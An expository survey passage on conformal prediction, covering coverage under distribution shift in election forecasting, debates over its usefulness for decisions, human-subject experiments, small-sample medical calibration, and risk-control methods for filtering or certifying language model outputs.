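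In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2022), Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani gave more weight to calibration examples that the analyst expects to resemble the new case. Unlike the earlier weighting for a known shift, their method does not need the likelihood ratio. Coverage falls by at most a weighted average of how much the data's distribution would change if each calibration example swapped places with the new case. Suppose this change is 0.02 for half the counties and 0.5 for the rest. Equal weights allow a loss of up to 26 percentage points, while putting 90% of the weight on the similar counties reduces the limit to 6.8. In the election data, the weighted methods came closer to 90% coverage than the unweighted ones. But nobody can measure these changes on election night, and concentrating the weight leaves fewer counties to calibrate on.

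Readers also care more about states than counties, and coverage for each county does not guarantee coverage for the state total. In a state with 64 counties of equal size, the typical error in the total is 8 times that of one county if the errors are independent and 64 times if they all move together, even though coverage in each county is the same. The first version of the model combined the counties by assuming normally distributed errors with equal correlations. In *Election modeling in 2024*, Cherian, Bronner and Candès called that version unstable and replaced it.

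The 2024 model combines two predictions of each county's margin, giving more weight to the more precise one. The first uses the county's previous margin, race and education, and is fitted to the counties that have finished counting, about 250 of them when it matters most. The second extrapolates from nearly complete counts and corrects for state voting rules that make late ballots favour one party. If the first is typically off by 4 points and the second by 2, the second gets 80% of the weight.

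To build its intervals, the model first runs a conformal method at every error level from 1% to 99%, which estimates the spread of errors in different groups of counties. It then refits the predictions on many simulated datasets, adds simulated errors to the uncounted votes and totals them by state. This assumes that the county errors left after fitting the model to the full results are independent. If the model errs in the same direction in neighbouring counties, the state intervals will be too narrow. Cherian and colleagues tested the central predictions on Florida's 2020 count, but their poster does not report coverage for the state intervals. The conformal step comes from later work by Gibbs, Cherian and Candès on coverage within groups, so the 2024 model draws less on the original 2019 method than its predecessor did.

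### Recht's critique and Hullman's reply

In early 2024 Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote a series of blog posts questioning whether guarantees of this kind help anyone make decisions. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University who studies how people use uncertain information, summarised his case and replied to it in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?*

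Recht's first objection is that a decision maker wants to know about the case at hand, while marginal coverage describes an average. He accused the field of confusing the probability that the algorithm is correct with the probability that the prediction is correct. A commenter on Hullman's post gave the example of sets that contain a single label, which look like confident answers. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients get a single diagnosis that is right 85% of the time, and the other 400 get longer lists that contain the right diagnosis 97.5% of the time. Coverage across all the patients is 90%, but a doctor who assumes that the single diagnoses are right 90% of the time will overestimate their accuracy.

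He also objected that researchers care more about coverage than about the width of the sets, even though a 95% guarantee is possible with only two data points if the sets contain every possible answer.

Another objection is that acting on predictions changes the data. If a hospital gives extra care to patients whom a model flags as likely to return, fewer of them will return, and the old calibration data no longer match the new patients. The problem is smaller for a diagnosis from a photograph, because the doctor's decision does not change the disease the photograph shows. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, proved that conformal prediction can in theory be extended to any distribution, including data that a system's own choices have altered. The general calculation is impractical, but they derived workable versions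 for some systems that choose their own data. These versions would be harder to use in a hospital, because it rarely has an exact rule for how its doctors respond to a prediction.

Recht's last point was about recourse, the chance to correct a mistake later. With several such chances, he wrote, "it almost doesn't matter if your prediction bands were correct". This is persuasive for a film recommendation but much less so for a missed cancer, where the later options are usually worse. Gelman replied that a single number can lose too much information when the decision is large and hard to reverse. If a forecast gives a candidate 49% of the vote with a standard deviation of 3 points, the candidate has about a 37% chance of winning, which a prediction of a loss would hide.

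Hullman accepted all the limitations but not the conclusion. The value of a prediction set depends on the decision, how the set was built and what the person deciding would otherwise see. A doctor shown three possible skin conditions might consider one that a single top prediction would have left out. The number of labels in the set also indicates how uncertain the model is. Hullman thought Recht had overlooked methods that give coverage within groups or classes, and doubted that anyone could settle the question without studying particular uses.

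### Choosing an action from a prediction set

A prediction set doesn't show which of its members are more likely. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, contrasted this with a calibrated probability, which a doctor can weigh against the consequences of different mistakes. Earlier work had shown that prediction sets are the best information for someone who wants to do as well as possible in the worst case, but many decision makers have other aims. *Conformal Prediction == Bayes?* (2025) makes a related objection. Bayesian methods produce a full probability distribution, which can be updated and used to compare decisions, whereas a conformal set becomes a distribution only after the analyst makes a further choice.

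*Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) gives a rule for the cautious case, which is to choose the action with the smallest expected loss under the worst distribution that the coverage guarantee allows. Suppose a set with 90% coverage contains a harmless rash and Lyme disease. Antibiotics have a loss of 2 for the rash, 0 for Lyme disease and 20 for a lymphoma that the set has left out. Referral to a specialist has a loss of 5 whatever the illness. The worst-case expected loss for antibiotics is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8, so they are the better choice. If a missed lymphoma has a loss of 100 instead, the figure rises to 11.8 and referral is better.

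This gives the set a definite use and shows why a doctor shouldn't ignore the illnesses outside it. But the calculation treats 90% as the probability for this patient, which marginal coverage does not provide.

### Experiments with people

Jesse Cresswell and colleagues ran a preregistered randomised trial comparing conformal sets with sets of a fixed size. Both kinds of set had the same coverage guarantee, so the main difference was whether the number of options varied with the difficulty of the case. In a comment on Hullman's post, they reported that people were significantly more accurate with the conformal sets. This is good evidence that varying the size helps, but it doesn't show that people benefit from the guarantee, since both groups had it.

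In a later paper, *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell and colleagues found in an experiment that the sets could widen differences in accuracy between groups. Giving every group the same coverage made this worse. A group whose cases are harder for the model needs larger sets to reach 90% coverage, and larger sets help the person choosing from them less. Making the set sizes more equal reduced the differences. Calibrating each group separately therefore fixes unequal coverage but may make the accuracy of people's decisions less equal.

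Hullman's own laboratory got more mixed results when it asked people to label images. Participants got no help or saw the model's top prediction, its top ten predictions or a conformal set with a 95% target. The two displays of top predictions included the model's probabilities. Hullman reported that conformal sets offered little advantage on images like those in the model's training data, and reduced accuracy for some types. The sets averaged about 11 labels for easy images and 30 for hard ones, so participants had a lot to read.

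On altered images unlike the training data, people did slightly better with the conformal sets than with either alternative, even though the sets averaged about 17 labels for easy images and 61 for hard ones, and sometimes had more than 100. The sets contained the right label for 95% of the altered images in the experiment, compared with 83% for the top ten predictions and 70% for the single top prediction. The advantage may simply come from including the right answer more often. Hullman noted that the results apply best where conformal coverage holds up better than the alternatives after a shift in the data, which a user may have no way of knowing beforehand.

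### Misreadings in medicine and small calibration sets

Doctors already work with lists of possible diagnoses, which makes prediction sets attractive in medicine. But Hullman's *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* found papers that described the sets as personalised measures of uncertainty. The model uses each patient's details to build the set, but the 90% coverage guarantee still refers to an average over patients.

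The conformity score only compares an answer with the model's prediction, so when a network is confidently wrong about an image from an unfamiliar scanner, its wrong answer can get a very good score. Other papers nevertheless treat the score as a detector of unusual patients. Even the most flexible of the newer methods for distribution shift require the user to choose which kinds of shift to protect against, though some papers suggest that these methods need no added knowledge. Hullman found the opposite mistake among sceptics, who criticise the simplest version of conformal prediction and then dismiss methods designed to give coverage within groups or under certain shifts.

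In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025), Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues argued that although the guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size, this means little to a hospital that calibrates only once. They trained a classifier to recognise nine types of tissue in images of the colon, then calibrated it repeatedly on small samples with a 90% coverage target. With 10 calibration images, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%, and the problem disappeared only with 200 images.

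These numbers are what the theory predicts, so they reveal no flaw in the theorem. With 10 examples, the threshold is the largest score, and the chance that its coverage is below 85% is 0.85 to the power of 10, or 19.7%. The chance is about 11% with 50 examples and under 2% with 200. The experiment does show that the usual guarantee gives little assurance to a clinic with few labelled cases.

Some guarantees apply to a single calibration set. Duchi's *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives new proofs that split conformal prediction achieves coverage close to its target with high probability once the calibration data are fixed. Kladny and colleagues recommend this kind of guarantee but consider it informative only when the calibration set is very large. A stricter threshold can help with moderate samples. With 10 examples, however, the threshold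 is already the largest score, and there is still a 35% chance that coverage is below 90%. A clinic that uses the largest score needs at least 29 examples to reduce that chance to 5%, and the resulting sets may be too large to be of much use.

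## 2021 to 2026: controlling errors in language model outputs

### Why text needs a different target

A classifier with 1,000 labels can compare each label's score with a threshold. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ possible replies of 20 tokens, too many for any procedure to score. Quach, Fisch and colleagues also pointed out in *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) that several replies may be acceptable, while a small change of wording can make one of them wrong. Even if a computer could list every acceptable reply, the set would be far too large to use.

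In risk control, the user instead chooses a loss, a number that measures how bad an output is, and the method bounds its expected value. For a tumour scan, the loss might be the share of the tumour that the model misses. For a chatbot, it might be 1 if the reply contains a false claim and 0 otherwise. The method then uses the calibration data to choose a setting, such as a confidence threshold, that keeps the expected loss at or below α.

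### Two kinds of guarantee

In *Learn then Test* (2021), Angelopoulos, Bates, Candès, Jordan and Lihua Lei treated the choice of setting as a series of hypothesis tests. Each test assumes that a setting's expected loss is above α and calculates the probability, called the p-value, of losses as low as those on the calibration data. A setting passes if its p-value is small enough.

Suppose the user wants at most 10% of replies to contain a false claim (α = 0.1), and 5 of 100 calibration replies at one setting contain one. If the true rate were above 10%, five or fewer failures would occur in at most 5.8% of samples, so the p-value is 5.8%. The setting passes if the user accepts a 10% chance of certifying an unsafe setting (δ = 0.1). With six failures, the p-value would be 11.7% and the setting would fail.

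Testing many settings makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes by luck. Dividing δ by the number of settings corrects for this, but with 20 settings it would allow only two failures in 100. A less strict option is to test the settings in an order fixed beforehand, from most cautious to least, and stop at the first one that fails the test. Both methods ensure that, with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration data, every certified setting has an expected loss of at most α. This holds however the loss varies from one setting to the next.

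Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, gave a simpler rule. Lihua Lei was again a co-author, but Candès was not. If B is the largest possible loss, the rule picks the least cautious setting at which

(L₁ + … + Lₙ + B)/(n+1) ≤ α,

where L₁ to Lₙ are the calibration losses. The extra B treats the new case as if it will go as badly as possible. If its loss were known, one could choose the least cautious setting with an average loss of at most α over all n+1 cases. Any of these cases is equally likely to be the new one, so its expected loss would be at most α too. The actual rule is at least as cautious, and extra caution cannot raise the expected loss if the loss never increases with caution.

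With 99 examples, α = 0.1 and a loss of 1 for each miss, the rule allows nine misses. The threshold is then the 90th smallest score, as in split conformal prediction, which is a special case of the rule.

In the example with 100 replies, Conformal Risk Control would accept a setting with nine failures, while Learn then Test accepts at most five. This is because Conformal Risk Control bounds only the expected loss averaged over calibration sets, while Learn then Test ensures that the chance of a particular calibration set giving an expected loss above α is at most δ. In a test on images of gut polyps with 1,000 calibration images and a 10% limit, Conformal Risk Control missed 9.87% of polyp pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points across 1,000 random splits. Many individual splits therefore had a measured loss above 10%.

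If a more cautious setting can increase the loss, Conformal Risk Control can miss its target by an arbitrary amount. One fix replaces each example's loss at a given setting with its worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with making the same replacement only after averaging the losses across examples. The second approach is less conservative, but its guarantee holds only in the limit as the calibration set grows.

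### Sampling several replies

Quach and colleagues, mostly at MIT, used Learn then Test to build sets of replies without listing every possible text. Their method draws replies from the model one at a time and discards any whose estimated quality is too low or that are too similar to one already kept. It stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough or when it reaches a limit on the number of samples.

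Calibration sets all three thresholds together. The set then contains an acceptable reply for at least the chosen share of new prompts, with probability at least 1−δ over the calibration data. For a chest X-ray, the set might contain several draft reports, at least one of which matches the radiologist's findings, but the doctor still has to work out which one.

More sampling does not help if the model never produces a correct answer. In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimate the lowest miss rate that a given number of samples allows. If no sampled answer is correct for 12 of 99 calibration questions, their estimate is 12/100, or 12%. They set their threshold with Conformal Risk Control, which also counts the new question as a possible miss, so in practice the user must accept a miss-rate limit of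 at least 13%.

### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, found a way to return a single reply. They treated each reply as the set of all statements that imply it. For example, the set for "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" includes the more specific "Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, Kentucky". A reply is correct exactly when its set contains the truth, and deleting claims from the reply makes the set larger. They could therefore use conformal prediction to choose how much to delete, without listing the set.

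Their method splits a reply into separate claims, gives each one a confidence score and keeps the claims that score above a threshold. To calibrate the method, someone marks the claims in other replies as true or false. The conformity score of a calibration reply is the highest confidence score among its false claims, or 0 if it has none. Split conformal prediction then computes the threshold from these conformity scores.

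Suppose there are nine calibration replies with conformity scores of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. For α = 0.2, the threshold is the eighth smallest, 0.7. A new reply about Marie Curie makes four claims:

| Claim | Confidence score | True? | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in Warsaw | 0.95 | Yes | Yes |
| She won two Nobel Prizes | 0.90 | Yes | Yes |
| She studied at the Sorbonne | 0.65 | Yes | No |
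| She died in 1935 | 0.40 | No | No |

The method removes the error, along with one true claim. On average over calibration sets, at least 80% of new replies from the same source will have no false claims left.

In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests on GPT-4, the method could raise the share of error-free replies from 30% to 80% for biographies, from 78% to 93% for short factual questions and from 75% to 95% for mathematics problems, while keeping most of the claims.

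### Coverage for chosen groups

In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024), Cherian, Gibbs and Candès identified two defects in this approach. First, its reliability varies by topic. Language models make more mistakes about obscure people than about famous ones, so a single threshold can be too lenient for claims about obscure people and too strict for claims about famous ones.

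Their remedy builds on a method that Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, had developed for prediction sets in general. The user chooses a list of functions f of the input X, and the method ensures that, for every f on the list and every weighted sum of them,

E[f(X) × (covered − (1−α))] = 0,

where "covered" is 1 if the set contains the true answer and 0 otherwise. If f is 1 for patients over 65 and 0 for everyone else, the equation means that coverage among patients over 65 is exactly 1−α. The groups can overlap, so the same calibration can cover patients over 65 and patients with diabetes. A function with varying positive values acts as a set of weights, and the guarantee then holds for a population reweighted in that way.

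The method replaces the single threshold with one that depends on the input, using quantile regression of the conformity scores on the chosen functions. If the only function is a constant, this gives the usual split threshold. If there is a function for each group, about a fraction α of each group's scores lie above the fitted threshold. To treat the new case like the calibration examples, the method includes it in the regression with a candidate answer's score, and keeps the answer if that score is no higher than the threshold. A small random adjustment makes the coverage exact.

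This is consistent with the impossibility result for conditional coverage because the list of functions is limited. For richer collections of functions, where exact coverage is impossible, Gibbs and colleagues estimate the remaining error.

Cherian and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5-Turbo's biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages, and measured popularity by page views in January 2023. They allowed up to three false claims per biography because the confidence scores were too poor to give a useful guarantee of no false claims. With Mohri and Hashimoto's single threshold, the error rate varied with popularity. The new method held the error rate close to the target at every level of popularity by keeping more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones. The evidence is most limited for people with fewer than 100 page views, who made up only 1.5% of the data,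 or about 88 of the 5,890 calibration biographies.

### Keeping more of the reply

The second defect is that claim deletion removes too many true claims. When asked how often people need a shingles vaccine, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote a short paragraph, and a 90% guarantee required deleting almost all of it. Cherian and colleagues kept nearly the whole paragraph by lowering the guarantee to 63%.

Their method chooses this level separately for each prompt, so a user can see which replies have weaker guarantees. On one part of the data, it finds how far the guarantee must fall to keep at least 70% of the claims, and fits a model that predicts this from features such as the length of the reply. It then calibrates the threshold on other data, using the predicted level for each example. The chosen functions include indicators for ranges of the stated probability, so among replies with a stated probability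 between 70% and 75%, for example, the share without false claims should match the average stated probability.

Cherian and colleagues also improved the confidence scores. One existing score comes from asking the model the same question five more times and checking whether the new replies support each claim. Others use the model's estimate of its accuracy, the probability it assigns to "true", or the claim's position in the reply. The new method learns the weighted combination of these scores that keeps the most claims after calibration.

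Learning the weights by gradient descent requires knowing how a small change in them would move the threshold. Quantile regression makes this possible because its fitted line passes exactly through a few of the calibration scores. Small changes to the weights usually leave the same points on the line, so the threshold's derivative can be found by solving a small system of linear equations.

The main test used four collections of medical questions, with 4,851 questions before filtering. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the replies and GPT-4o split them into claims. At a fixed 90% guarantee, the learned score kept 39% of claims on average, compared with 24% for the score based on repeated questions. With the adaptive level, most replies kept at least 70% of their claims. The stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched the measured rates. These 2024 results come from a now-old model,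 and a newer model with fewer errors would need fewer deletions for the same guarantee.

### Selecting replies that need no review

A second line of work leaves each output unchanged and selects which ones to trust. It began with outlier detection, for which Bates, Candès, Lihua Lei, Romano and Sesia defined a conformal p-value. To compute it for a new case, count the calibration scores at least as large as the new case's score, add one, and divide by n+1, where n is the number of calibration scores. If only one of 99 normal payments has a score at least as large as a new payment's, the p-value is 2/100.

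Flagging every payment with a p-value below 0.05 would produce many false alarms on a large scale. Among 1,000 payments, 50 of them fraudulent, it would flag about 48 of the 950 normal ones. Bates and colleagues instead used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method from 1995 that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong items among those selected. The procedure sorts the m p-values and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kq/m, where q is the limit. It then selects the k cases with the smallest p-values. With p-values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.60 and q = 0.1, it selects the first three.

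Jin and Candès adapted this to finding cases with a good but unknown outcome, such as drug candidates that bind strongly to a target. Gui, Jin and Ren applied it to language models in *Conformal Alignment* (2024). They train a model to predict whether an output meets a chosen standard, such as agreement with an expert's report. They then compare each new output's predicted quality with that of labelled outputs that failed the standard. If nine of 999 calibration outputs failed but scored at least as high as the new output, its p-value is 10/1,000. A hospital could use the selected reports directly and send the rest to a radiologist. On average, at most a share q of the selected reports would be wrong. Gui and colleagues tested the method on question answering and radiology reports, and found that a moderate number of labelled outputs was enough to train the predictor.

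The false discovery rate is an average, so a rate of 10% could mean that 5% of selected reports are wrong on nine days out of ten and 55% on the tenth. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, give a bound on the actual share of wrong selections that holds, with a chosen probability, at every possible threshold at once. The calculation works because the p-values of ordinary cases depend only on how their scores rank among the calibration scores. A computer can simulate those ranks without using the data and find a limit that the p-values rarely cross.

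Users can therefore look at the results before deciding how many cases to select, whereas the usual guarantee would no longer hold if they did so. In an experiment on drugs and their targets, the new bounds were much tighter than earlier ones. Song and colleagues did not test them on language models, but the same calculation applies to selecting a model's replies.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) take a related approach to chatbots that can decline to answer. For each of K uncertainty thresholds, they calculate an upper bound on the error rate among accepted answers. With ten thresholds, δ = 0.1 and 50 errors among 1,000 accepted answers, their simpler formula gives a bound of 9.8%, which meets a 10% limit. Their proof requires fixing the thresholds beforehand and dividing δ by K. Their algorithm as printed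 does neither, so the theorem does not cover it.

### Certifying the first steps of a solution

Deleting claims one by one works badly for mathematics, where each step relies on earlier ones. In *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026) keep the steps of a solution up to the first one whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. They use Conformal Risk Control to set the threshold so that the kept part contains a labelled error in at most 5% of problems on average. Another model can finish the solution from there.

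They compared this with giving the second model the question alone, the full original solution, or the full solution only when it passed a similar test. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers on two sets of arithmetic and school mathematics problems, alongside the result for the best of these three alternatives in each case.

| Second model | Arithmetic: certified steps | Arithmetic: best alternative | GSM8K: certified steps | GSM8K: best alternative |
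|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 88.7 | 83.4 | 88.3 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.4 | 90.8 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 85.0 | 78.8 | 87.4 | 84.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4 | 90.5 | 73.9 | 74.6 |

Certified steps did best in five of the eight comparisons. Cheung and colleagues suggest that the second Llama model tended to repeat the mistakes of the first, which had written the original solutions. The guarantee covers only the kept steps, so it does not ensure a correct final answer.

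### Labels, new prompts and empty replies

All these methods need a way to decide what counts as correct. For the medical questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo checked its own claims against reference answers, many of which language models had written. If the labeller finds no errors in 90 of 100 filtered replies, but has missed a false claim in 4 of those 90, only 86 are free of errors. Mohri and Hashimoto say the guarantee works with any definition of correctness, including an expert's judgement, but expert labels are expensive. Cherian and colleagues note that the earlier biography experiment had labels for only 25 people, and they used automatic labels to study thousands.

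Users' prompts can also differ from the calibration prompts. Suppose replies about obscure people contain errors 25% of the time after filtering and other replies 6.25% of the time. If obscure people make up a fifth of the calibration prompts, the average error rate is 10%, but if they make up three fifths of users' questions, it rises to 17.5%. The conditional method can prevent this if popularity is among the chosen functions. It offers no such guarantee for changes those functions don't cover, and a new version of the language model would require recalibration. Cheung and colleagues also found higher error rates on the longest solutions and the harder problems, even when the data source stayed the same.

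A third objection is that an empty reply contains no false claims, so a method can meet its guarantee by deleting nearly everything. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, using replies from Llama 3.3 70B and labels from GPT-5.4. On competition mathematics problems, claim deletion left very many solutions incomplete once the target was 60% or higher. Their alternative samples 20 whole replies and returns one whose claims have a high enough combined confidence score, or declines to answer. When it answered, its solutions were more often complete than those left by claim deletion, and the share of complete solutions rose with the target.

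The new method did less well on biographies. GPT-5.4, acting as judge, rated its answers higher than those from claim deletion when it gave one, but rated claim deletion higher once refusals were counted. The answers the new method did give were also slightly less likely to be entirely true, because it meets its target partly by refusing to answer, which counts as correct.
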